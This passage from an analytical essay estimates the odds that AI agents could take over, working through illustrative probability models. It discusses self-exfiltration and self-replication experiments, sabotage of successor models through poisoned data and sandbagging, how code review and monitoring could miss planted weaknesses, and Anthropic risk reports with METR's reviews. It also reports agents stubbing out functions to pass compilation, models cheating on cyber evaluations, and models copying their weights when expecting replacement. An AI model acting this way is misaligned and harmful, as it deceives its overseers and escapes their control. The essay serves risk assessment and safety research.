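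The agents' job allowed them to change any part of Bun, so they could affect it without exceeding their permissions. Claude Code has run on the new version since 17 June. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his own copy of Claude Code and concluded that the new Bun was running on millions of devices. A rogue agent's most promising option would probably have been to leave a hidden weakness in Bun for a later AI to use, which is one of the pathways in Anthropic's risk reports.

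The port added about a million lines, or about 92,000 a day, far more than one person can read. Sumner read a lot of the new code alongside the old, but he relied mainly on reviews by Claude and on Bun's existing tests. At least two copies of Claude reviewed the work of each copy that wrote code. The reviewers saw only the proposed change, without the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to look for faults. The new version also had to pass Bun's tests, which make more than a million checks on each of the main operating systems. Sumner confirmed that the tests were running before he merged the code himself.

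These checks were much better at finding mistakes than they would be at finding sabotage. A test can confirm that a program does what it should, but it usually can't show that the program does nothing else. Reviewers running on the same model as a rogue writer might share its aims, or at least its blind spots. The checks didn't catch even all the accidental faults in time, since Sumner lists 19 that the rewrite introduced and the team later fixed. Anthropic's automated security reviewer has examined the code 11 times since the merge, but it is also a version of Claude. The close translation did help the defenders, because anyone could compare the new code with the original, and an addition with no counterpart there would look suspicious.

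Sumner also caught some bad behavior by watching how the agents worked. Early on, copies of Claude ran commands that interfered with one another's unfinished changes. Later, when he wanted all the code to compile, they replaced some functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. He fixed both problems by changing the instructions. When heavy tests threatened to overwhelm the machine, he decided that instructions were not enough and used software to limit the resources each process could use. These cases suggest that a supervisor can notice conspicuous misbehavior in a project too large to read, though none of them was an attempt to gain power.

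A hidden weakness in Bun would have fallen far short of a takeover. The agents that planted it would have stopped running when the job ended, with no money or machines of their own. Some later AI would have had to find the weakness, share the earlier agents' aims and use it before anyone repaired it. Even then, access to a large number of programmers' computers is much less than control over governments or armies. Sumner doesn't say what passwords or internet access the agents had, so it is hard to know whether they had a better option.

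As an illustration, the first step might be certain in this case, with a 30% chance of going unnoticed, 10% of surviving the response, 5% of gaining lasting resources and 0.1% of turning them into decisive power. Multiplied together, these give odds of about one in 670,000, three times those of the ordinary coding agent. The ranking seems right, though the exact ratio means little. The port gave agents unusually good access to other people's computers but no obvious way to turn that access into lasting power.

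### Why Anthropic expects less danger from outside use

Anthropic also thinks that its customers' use of its models is less likely to cause a catastrophe than its own use. Claim 5.4 of the August 2026 Risk Report gives two reasons. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic*, the company argues that outside use is likely to be lower in volume and more conservative.

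Lower volume means fewer chances for an attempt. More conservative use presumably means that customers give agents narrower permissions and check their work more closely, which lowers each attempt's odds of success. A customer who asks for a new button on a website gives an agent much less opportunity for a takeover than a laboratory that lets it work on the code for training its successor.

Many outside programmers use Claude Code, so the claim about low outside volume may apply only to the models the report covers. These were Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model known only as "Model 2", which nobody outside Anthropic could use when the report's coverage ended on 15 July. Low outside volume is a good reason not to worry much about customers' use of those two models. It is a weaker reason for older, widely used models, where the better reassurance is that they are less capable. Outside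 volume could also rise soon after a new model's general release.

Less is known about whether outside use is more conservative. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) admits that the company knows less about how others use its models than about its own use. Customers vary in how closely they check the AI's work, and the AI would do best to choose the most careless one, so their average level of care is not a very good guide to its odds.

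Anthropic is also better placed than an outside customer to detect misbehavior by the agents it uses. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August, describes how the company extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents. An outside customer has to rely more on its own tests and staff. So an agent used outside Anthropic may have fewer and worse opportunities but a better chance of going unnoticed. Anthropic's conclusion still seems right for an ordinary company, because even an unmonitored agent would have to get through the last three steps.

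These are also Anthropic's judgments about its own products. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can now demand an outside audit of the risk reports but has not done so. Because of incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic now calls the overall risk from misaligned models "low rather than very low".

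### Agents in governments and other AI companies

The strongest exception is an agent used by an organization that already has a great deal of power. Two of the eight pathways in Anthropic's August report concern such organizations. In one, a model undermines research at another well-funded AI developer, and in the other it undermines decisions within a major government. Both deployments are plausible, since in February Anthropic expected major governments and technology companies, including some of its rivals in frontier AI, to make substantial use of Claude Opus 4.6.

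An agent in an ordinary company would have to turn a few stolen resources into decisive power, whereas an agent in a government, which already has such power, would need only to influence how people use it. If this raised the chance of the last step in the first example from 0.1% to 2% and changed nothing else, the odds of success would rise from one in 2 million to one in 100,000. An agent at a rival AI developer might be able to affect the training of later models, and that influence could outlast its own deployment.

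There are good reasons not to raise the odds much further. Many government employees use agents that have no contact with anything important, and an agent that repairs a tax website is still mostly an ordinary coding agent. Major decisions also involve many people, and officials can often reverse a bad one. An agent that misled researchers at a rival developer would be helping to shape another company's model, which might not share the agent's goals, so it could do a lot of damage there and gain very little for itself.

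Sabotage by an agent matters even if takeover remains unlikely. Anthropic's February report focuses on sabotage that could raise the chance of a global catastrophe by half or more. An agent with no chance of taking over could still do this, for example by making an unsafe model look safe. An agent can therefore be much more likely to succeed at this kind of sabotage than to take over.

How much higher the odds are depends largely on supervision. In the same report, Anthropic considers such harm very unlikely if models can't reliably do complex technical work and people review and rework everything the models produce. It calls the harm "highly plausible" if organisations routinely let models do major technical work with as little oversight as a senior employee might get, though the likelihood would also depend on the models' goals and how well people monitored them. The port of Bun was somewhere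 between these two cases, since one person supervised what would have been a year's work for three engineers.

Anthropic can do less to detect or limit harm from its models in other organisations than in its own. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic*, the company says that for each of the eight pathways, either the harm is unlikely to begin or Anthropic could detect or limit it in time. That claim is harder to accept for the two pathways that involve outside organisations. A government with secrets to protect has good reason not to let a private company read its agents' work, and a rival developer has commercial reasons to refuse as well. In both cases, the customer's own staff would be best able to notice a problem, but they may know much less than Anthropic about how the model tends to misbehave.

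## How far does access to a cluster or a cloud account raise the odds?

The coding agent in the previous estimate has no machines or money of its own, and it stops working when its developer cuts it off. Credentials for a cluster or a cloud account give an agent machines to use, at least for a while. They help most with the first two of the five steps to a takeover, which are reaching beyond the agent's permissions and going unnoticed long enough to benefit. They help much less with surviving the response, gaining lasting resources and turning those resources into decisive power.

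### What the credentials change

An agent that can start programs on other machines can leave one running after its session ends. It can also use more computing power than its task requires, and may be able to reach machines that block connections from outside the organisation. On a cluster with tens of thousands of jobs, like the one Claude repaired for an Anthropic engineer, people could easily miss an extra one.

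These advantages last only as long as the account does. Its owner can cancel the credentials and delete every machine the agent started, and the cloud company can suspend the whole account. The agent has also spent the owner's money without earning any, and the spending will appear on a bill.

The agent would also need a model to run on the machines. A customer's cloud account usually doesn't contain the weights of Claude or GPT, so an agent there can't copy itself. It could leave behind a program that sends requests to its developer's servers, but the developer could block them. It could also install an open-weight model, which anyone can download. That model could keep running without the developer, but it would probably be weaker and would have no particular reason to share the agent's aims. Relying on it lowers W in the break-even formula, because a takeover by a different model may be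 worth little to the agent that started it.

An agent could steal its own weights, which researchers call self-exfiltration, only if it worked somewhere it could reach them, such as on its developer's cluster. Self-replication is broader and means that a model sets up working copies of itself that can make more copies.

### What an escaped copy would need

A copy of a frontier model would first need a lot of hardware. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that some frontier models are believed to have more than 5 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights. If each parameter takes up one byte of memory, the weights alone would fill at least 63 high-end AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, 64 chips would cost about $92,000 a month. The chips could work on many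 tasks at once, but the copy would have to pay that rent every month or keep stealing access to suitable machines.

Early evidence suggested that models were bad at earning money. Anthropic (2025) noted that Claude Opus 4 tried to receive payments at account numbers it had made up. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but an escaped copy would still need customers or victims who paid without finding out what it was. It would also have to replace failed machines and closed accounts without help from engineers.

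A stray copy's developer would have the same model as the copy, along with far more chips and a legal income. Anthropic, for example, could assign some of its tens of thousands of internal agents to search for the copy.

The copy would also become outdated. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) cites results implying that the length of software tasks AI models can complete has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. If that continued, the newest models could handle tasks about seven times as long after a year. To keep up, the copy would have to improve itself, and training normally takes much more computing power than running a finished model.

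Rivals could catch up with the escaped copy by downloading an open-weight model. In July 2026, AISI found that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. So within about six months of its escape, the copy might be competing for poorly protected computers with anyone who had downloaded a comparable model, and its main advantage would be that nobody was monitoring it.

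### Anthropic's assessment of the escape pathway

In its February risk report, Anthropic considered "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" as one of eight pathways to catastrophe. In this pathway, Claude Opus 4.6 would copy its own weights, or another model's, to an outside server, set up the software to run them, and then buy or steal more computing power. Anthropic thought the theft would take only a few actions, though highly suspicious ones. It thought keeping the operation going would take sustained work near or beyond the limits of Opus 4.6's abilities.

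Anthropic listed five factors that reduced the risk. It rated three as moderate: its internal monitoring, the model's apparent lack of any hidden goal that would lead it to escape, and the limited harm an escaped copy could do. It rated the other two, the extra security around the weights and the model's poor ability to fund itself, as weak. The case for low risk therefore relied more on the model not trying to escape, or being caught if it did, than on it being unable to take the weights.

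Anthropic's most relevant argument here is that even a copy that had found machines to run on would have little potential to cause catastrophic or irreversible harm compared with most of the other pathways. Even if nobody was looking for it, the copy might run out of money or hit a technical fault and shut down. Anthropic added that catching Claude in the act might reduce risk by more than a successful escape would increase it. That is plausible if the first attempt fails and people respond well to the warning, but an escape that nobody noticed would give no warning.

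The escaped copy might also refuse to help. Anthropic had found no consistent hidden goals in Opus 4.6, so it expected any escape to begin with an unusual situation that set off bad behavior. A fresh copy on another server wouldn't be in that situation and might behave normally. The original would then need something like a jailbreak (a prompt that overcomes a model's training) to get the copy to cooperate. The five-step estimate doesn't include this obstacle.

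Even if an escaped AI never managed to do anything on its new server, criminals might steal its weights from there if the security was weaker than Anthropic's. This would add to the risk of misuse by people, but it wouldn't make a takeover by the AI more likely.

Parts of this assessment may not apply to newer models. Anthropic expected Opus 4.6 to reveal its intentions in its written reasoning and to fail visibly much more often than it succeeded. Those expectations are less reassuring for a model that is better at long, complicated tasks.

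### Tests of the skills for self-replication

AISI's main test of these skills is *RepliBench*, which Black and colleagues introduced in 2025. Its 86 tasks, in 20 groups, test how well a model can obtain resources, take model weights, set up copies and keep them running. One task is to pass financial services' identity checks, and another is to buy computing power from a cloud company. The five models in the original study could rent cloud machines and take weights past simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies running reliably.

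AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks progress on 11 of the 20 groups. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. The strongest models did best on simplified versions of the early stages, which involve obtaining computing power and money. They still had trouble setting up copies on new machines and keeping access to those machines.

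Cloud credentials help mainly with the tasks these models already did best. An agent with someone else's account doesn't have to buy computing power or pass an identity check, but it still has to keep its access once the owner starts looking for the agent. AISI thought models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions, where they would have to complete several actions in a row without detection.

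AISI also had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously, but other researchers have produced attempts by putting models under pressure. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tried to replicate when they had access to a cluster and faced operational pressures. It also cites a 2024 experiment in which models that expected to be replaced sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server.

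Air and colleagues at the safety group Palisade Research tested whether models could combine the skills to break into another computer and set up a working AI model there. The researchers told the models to do this, so the experiment measured only ability. Excluding refusals, Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of runs, Opus 4.5 in 16% and Opus 4.6 in 81%. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33%, though it refused in more than half of all its runs.

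The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so the researchers gave them the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B to copy, an open-weight model small enough to run on two high-end chips. Several Qwen models did copy themselves, and the best succeeded in 33% of runs. In a separate demonstration, that model started from a single prompt in Canada and copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India, one after another, in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

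These results are impressive, but the targets were easy. Each had one simple weakness, no further defences, and a chip powerful enough to run the model, which most computers lack. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compares such test environments to "soft jelly". He adds that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network each time the model copied itself would be very noticeable. The 5-trillion-parameter model in the example above would be 50 times that size.

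### Small models on cheap devices

Small models would avoid much of this hardware trouble. In October 2026, Anthropic published a study of whether such models could spread across household devices. Nolan describes how the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the model, but together they could run it slowly.

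In a separate experiment, the researchers put an AI worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, on one of eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. Its task was to reach the others and get a working model running on each. GLM-5.2, a much larger model than those the study mainly examined, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller open-weight models managed individual steps but couldn't complete the whole process. When small models left notes for later copies, their success at the setup stage rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Anthropic expects a small model to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

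Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers' own software launched the models, that the researchers told the models to spread, and that the target machines required no password. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) adds that the researchers had removed some security steps. Kurtzer is right that nobody has shown a small model spreading across real household devices. The results are better evidence that cheap hardware can run such a model than that the model could spread to that hardware.

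Programming ability also seems to limit self-replication by small models. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could write a program that copies itself, and counted a success only if the copy could also make a working copy. Five frontier models and two open-weight models of about 30 billion parameters succeeded, but none of the 18 smaller or compressed models that the researchers ran on their own machines did.

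Anthropic thinks a worm built on small models would spread slowly, doubling every few days, but would be hard to eliminate. If it eventually took over a million TV boxes and each copy of the model needed 15 boxes, there would be about 67,000 copies. That is more than the number of agents on Anthropic's internal platform, but each copy would be slow and far less capable. The copies might do a lot of damage, and people might never find them all, but that would still fall far short of becoming a government that nobody can remove.

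### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

Credentials also matter because they give an agent a place to start inside an organisation. AISI uses a simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", to test how far an AI can get when it starts with access to the network. According to AISI, the network has about 20 machines in four separate sections, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack.

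In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", AISI's other simulated network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

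Because the attack has 32 steps, a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly increase the rate of completed attacks. If the steps were equally hard and independent, a model with about a 96.3% chance of success at each step would complete the attack 30% of the time. Raising that chance by about two percentage points, to 98.4%, would double the completion rate to 60%.

These results are a good reason to raise the first step's probability for an agent with credentials. They are weaker evidence about the second step, because the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. An agent that moved quickly and left obvious traces could get a perfect score in the simulation but be removed from a real network within an hour.

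### Why a test score can't be read as takeover odds

Some high scores don't show that a model succeeds reliably. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task groups in *RepliBench*, but a task counted as a success if any of ten attempts worked. A model with a 7% chance of success per attempt would have about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. In a real network, the first failure might alert the defenders and leave no chance to try again.

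An agent that succeeds at one stage may also fail at the next. In the Palisade experiment, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gained full control of the target in 64% of runs but produced a working copy in only 19%. The researchers then started again from machines with successful copies, and the success rates for the next two links in the chain were 9% and 6%. Multiplying 19%, 9% and 6% gives about a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing all three links without a failure. A copy that could keep trying would have a better chance, if nobody noticed the failed attempts.

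Cheating can also inflate test scores. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut to the expected answer may get credit for an attack it could not have carried out. Finding the shortcut still shows some skill, though perhaps not the skill the test was meant to measure.

The largest gap is at the end of the chain. All of these tests stop when the model has taken over a network or made some working copies, so they cover roughly the first two steps of the estimate and perhaps part of the third. None of them tests whether a model could earn enough to cover its costs for years, and no simulation of 20 computers could show whether it can gain power over a country. Anthropic said in 2025 that it didn't understand its risk pathways well enough to agree on a precise probability for them.

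Anthropic and OpenAI have also given replication less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues recount that Anthropic first treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, then only as a checkpoint, and in 2026 dropped it from the relevant thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release. This makes sense if an escaped copy could do little, but would be a mistake if copies became able to support themselves.

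### An illustrative rating

Suppose an agent without credentials has a 10% chance at each of the five steps, which gives it a one in 100,000 chance of takeover. Now give it broad control of a cloud account, and suppose this raises the first two steps to 90% and leaves the others at 10%. Its odds become

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00081,

or about 0.08%. Both of the first two steps have become nine times as likely, so the product is 81 times as high.

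How much access raises the odds depends heavily on the starting figures. The ordinary coding agent in the earlier example already had a 50% chance at the first step and 20% at the second, so raising both to 90% raises its overall odds less than it would for an agent that started lower.

| Starting figures | Without credentials | With credentials | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% at every step | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 1,200 | 81-fold |
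| The ordinary coding agent | 1 in 2 million | About 1 in 250,000 | 8-fold |

The 90% figure for going unnoticed is generous, since cloud accounts come with logs and bills. But even if the first two steps were certain, the odds would rise only to 0.1% in the first case and one in 200,000 in the second. No amount of access can raise the odds above the product of the last three steps' probabilities.

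An ambitious AI with break-even odds of 1% would therefore turn down the opportunity in either case. Self-replication might make the third step easier, because defenders would have to find and disable every copy. But even if the odds of that step also rose to 90% in the first case, the overall odds would be about 0.7%, still below 1%. An AI with break-even odds of one in a million would make the attempt in either case if it had credentials, but would decline as an ordinary coding agent.

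These figures assume broad control of an account. A key that can only read error logs would barely change the odds, and a strict spending limit would remove much of the benefit of a key with broader permissions. An agent with access to its developer's cluster might have better odds than the table shows, because it may be able to reach its own weights and enough chips to run them.

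## What are the odds inside a laboratory that automates its own research?

Agents that do AI research inside a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI probably have better takeover odds than almost any other agents in use today. They often have access to a computing cluster, where they may be able to reach their own weights and enough chips to run them. They also help build the next model, which gives them a kind of influence that an agent couldn't get from a cloud account.

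This influence could avoid the problem that kept the earlier estimates low. An ordinary coding agent easily loses whatever it has gained, because it stops working when its developer cuts it off. But if an agent changed how a later model was trained, the change could still take effect after the developer had retired the agent. The developer would then give the later model the chips, money and work that an escaped copy would have to earn or steal.

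### Taking power directly or through a successor

A direct attempt might involve running an unauthorised copy of the model on the company's own machines, which Anthropic calls a persistent rogue internal deployment. The copy wouldn't need rented chips, and it could look like just one of thousands of jobs. But the company could stop it as soon as someone found it, so this route has much the same weakness as a stolen cloud account.

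The indirect route is to influence successor models. An agent that prepares training data could add examples that teach a particular goal. An agent that writes or grades tests could make a flawed model look safe. An agent that does safety research could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. It might do this slightly in every project or ruin one important result.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which AI agents secretly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. These cases are good evidence that some models will attempt such tampering, but they don't show that it would change a successor in the way the agent wanted.

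That would be difficult. A frontier model learns from so much data that a few thousand bad examples might have no effect or an unexpected one. Later training might remove the effect, and tests might reveal it. The company might also never release the model. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, one of the models in its August risk report. An agent that had influenced Model 2 would have affected only Anthropic's internal work, though this might include building the next model.

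### Splitting the odds in two

For the indirect route, the success odds are the product of two probabilities:

p = a × b

Here a is the chance that the local act works, meaning that the agent changes a successor and the change lasts. b is the chance that this change later leads to a takeover. The same five steps as before can give rough figures for both, though these are again only illustrations.

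| Step | Illustrative odds | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reach something that affects a successor | 90% | The agent's job may already include it |
| Go unnoticed | 20% | The company watches closely but has a lot to watch |
| Survive later training and tests | 10% | Either could remove the change |
| Gain lasting resources | 20% | The developer supplies them but can take them back |
| Turn them into decisive power | 0.5% | The successor is more capable, but people still run governments and armies |

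The first three steps give a = 1.8%, and the last two give b = 0.1%. Multiplying them gives odds of takeover of about one in 56,000. That is 36 times the figure for the ordinary coding agent and between four and five times that for the same agent with cloud credentials.

Much more is known about one of these factors than the other. Researchers can test whether an agent can slip a bad change past a reviewer, and they can train a model on tainted data to see what happens. No experiment measures b. If agents sabotaged training 90% of the time in a test, that would be alarming, but with b at 0.1%, the odds of a takeover would still be only about one in 1,100.

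### Would sabotage be worth it to the agent?

The earlier break-even formula assumed that an attempt either succeeds or leaves the AI worse off. Quiet sabotage can also fail and leave the AI no worse off, because people may miss a bad training example, or find it and assume it was a mistake, and keep using the agent as before.

Let c be the chance that people recognise the sabotage as deliberate and act against the agent. Let S be the value to the agent of a takeover by its successor. The other letters mean what they did before, so N is the value of carrying on, L is the value of failure and I is the inhibition cost. An attempt pays when

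pS + cL + (1 − p − c)N − I > N.

The break-even odds are therefore

p* = (c(N − L) + I) / (S − N),

provided that S is greater than N. Suppose, as before, that N is 1 and L is 0, and that the agent has a 10% chance of being caught.

| Value of the successor's takeover (S) | Inhibition (I) | Break-even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0 | 1.1% |
| 1 or less | 0 | No odds are enough |

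In the earlier example, an ambitious AI with no inhibition needed a 1% chance of success. Here it needs only 0.1%, because it risks so little. Inhibition also matters more, since an inhibition of 1 doubled the break-even odds in the earlier example and multiplies them by 11 here. Training agents to dislike deception may therefore do more to prevent quiet sabotage than to prevent an open bid for power.

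The value of S depends on whether the successor would share the agent's goals. An agent that ruined safety research might make its successor more dangerous without making it more likely to share those goals. To pass on a particular goal, the agent would have to control the training much more precisely, which lowers a. So the easiest kinds of sabotage tend to be the least rewarding for the agent. This is only limited reassurance for people, because a successor with entirely different goals could still take over.

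As with an open attempt, an agent that expects to be replaced has less to lose, so the chance of being caught may do little to deter it.

### How Anthropic's case for low risk has changed

Anthropic's risk reports are the most detailed published attempt to rate the risk of this kind of deployment. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025), covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and described the risk as "very low, but not fully negligible".

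The pilot considered nine pathways. Four of them ran through the company's own research:

- sandbagging across safety research
- sabotaging particular safety projects
- leaving hidden weaknesses in code to help later misaligned models
- poisoning the training data of later models.

The other five were damaging leaks, self-exfiltration, a rogue internal deployment, sabotage at other AI developers, and sabotage of government decisions. Later reports reduced the list to eight.

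The pilot relied on three general claims: that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, that it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on such tasks, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that were consistent across conversations. The first two claims are about ability, so they are less likely to hold as models improve.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was very low on every pathway but only "mostly" agreed with the second and third claims. It pointed out that a model might be able to act on a simple harmful thought without writing it down, so Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would miss. METR thought this was unlikely and that a model with such limited abilities would pose little risk of sabotage anyway.

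METR also disagreed with Anthropic's argument that a misaligned model would gain little by pretending to be weak. Anthropic had reasoned that people would use such a model less and give it fewer opportunities. METR replied that the model might hide its abilities, or mislead researchers about longer-term trends, while it waited for a better chance. METR seems right, since looking harmless may be how a model gets that chance.

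In February 2026, Anthropic still called the risk "very low" for Opus 4.6. It published a sabotage report on that model and a general report. The general report also covered the danger that AI might automate research so well that people couldn't keep up with the consequences, which could happen even with perfectly obedient models.

In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low" because of the incidents in its cybersecurity tests, though it noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". Its rating for automated research was also "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes that rating as unchanged but held with noticeably less conviction, because models had reached the top of the best task-based tests. But METR gives the February rating as "very low", which would make August's an increase. Anthropic also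 revised its threshold for automated research between the two reports, so the ratings may not be strictly comparable.

### The argument of August 2026

The argument about misalignment in the Anthropic report for August has eight main claims.

| Claim | Subject | Anthropic's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
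| 3 | The models have unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive | Very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that depends on context | Low |
| 5 | Safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4 | Likely |
| 6 | Safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| 7 | Anthropic has considered the right threats | Sufficiently |
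| 8 | Risk from misalignment that someone deliberately engineered | Low |

Covert capabilities are, roughly, abilities to do harm without anyone noticing. Pervasive misalignment would affect a model's behavior nearly everywhere, while context-dependent misalignment would appear only in certain situations. A mild example of the latter is a model that cheats when a task looks impossible but otherwise behaves well.

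The argument relies much less on models being bad at long tasks than the pilot's argument did. It relies more on Anthropic's judgment that the models have no severe hidden flaw and that people would catch most of the harm from lesser flaws. This change makes sense for models that now do much of the company's research, but hidden motives are harder to measure than performance on a task.

Claim 3 matters most, because Anthropic has less confidence in its safeguards against a pervasively misaligned model. Anthropic supports it with four claims, based on its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to produce bad results, the way it trained these models, and its tests of their alignment. It uses no word stronger than "unlikely" for any of the four alone, but concludes "very unlikely" from them together. That is reasonable if the four could fail only for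 separate reasons, but a model good enough at hiding its motives might undermine several of them at once.

Claim 5 separates reversible threats, such as a hidden weakness in code that engineers can remove once they find it, from irreversible ones, such as the theft of model weights. Sandbagging spread across many projects has its own subclaim, presumably because there may be no single act to catch. A slightly disappointing experiment looks much the same whether the agent held back or the idea was poor. The last part of claim 5 covers use outside the company, which Anthropic considers less dangerous.

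Anthropic admits four limitations. The models might have stronger covert capabilities, and recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. Context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find, and more harmful, than Anthropic expects. Models' abilities and inclinations might also change suddenly as they get larger. Sudden change is the most troubling limitation for the indirect route, since a larger successor might be able to exploit an opening that was useless to the agent that made it.

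The report also contains Claude's own review of the assessment. A model may well spot mistakes in the reasoning, but its approval is weak evidence about any motives it might be hiding.

### What METR could check

METR had much more access in some of its reviews than in others. For the pilot, Anthropic shared an unredacted report and other internal material, answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees. METR listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues in an earlier version of its review. The final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in response.

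METR (2026) received a version of the Opus 4.6 report that included five passages missing from the public one. It also saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

METR was most critical of the February general report's conclusions about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and people often answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More importantly, Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

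METR agreed with the "very low" rating only because of evidence outside the report, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. An outside reviewer can therefore endorse a company's conclusion while rejecting the argument for it.

METR reviewed the August report in two parts. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions after hearing from the company. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz says METR questions the methodology but affirms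 that the risk is low.

The reviewers had much better access for the other part, which METR published in November alongside its 11-week investigation. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

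So METR had the least access on misalignment, the risk whose rating had just risen. A reviewer who sees only a company's report can check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, but not whether the company left out something worse. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was somewhat reassured by how much Anthropic had disclosed, assuming it wasn't silently omitting the worst.

METR depends somewhat on the companies it studies. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, but AI companies give it free access to their models.

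### What "low" means

People can read a word like "low" as different probabilities, and this can change the result greatly. In claims 3 and 6, one reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 5% and "somewhat likely" to mean 60%, which leaves a 2% chance that a model is pervasively misaligned and the safeguards fail. Another reader might take the same words to mean 0.1% and 80%, which leaves a 0.02% chance, a hundred times smaller, even though both readers accept everything Anthropic wrote. To get the chance of a catastrophe, either reader would still have to multiply their figure by the chance that such a model could and would cause one.

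The ratings also cover more than takeover. In the pilot, sabotage risk meant the risk of "misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". A model could contribute to a catastrophe without any AI taking power, so the chance of a takeover should be lower than whatever chance of catastrophe a "low" rating represents.

Most importantly, Anthropic's ratings include the chance that a model would misbehave at all, whereas p is the chance that a takeover attempt would succeed if the model made one. A model with a 1% chance of attempting a takeover and a 5% chance of success if it does poses an overall risk of 0.05%. So does a model with a 50% chance of making an attempt and a 0.1% chance of success. A company could reasonably give both models the same rating, even though p is 50 times higher for the first.

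The reports are therefore most informative about p where they discuss abilities and safeguards, mainly in claims 1, 5 and 6. Claims 2 and 4 combine ability with inclination, and claim 3 is almost entirely about inclination. Using the overall rating as an estimate of p would mean assuming some of the good behavior that the estimate is supposed to help explain.

### How fast the odds could rise

Any rating of a laboratory goes out of date quickly. The Indian Express reports that after the August report's cut-off date of 15 July, Anthropic finished training Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October. By the time METR published its review in November, Anthropic had two models newer than those reviewed.

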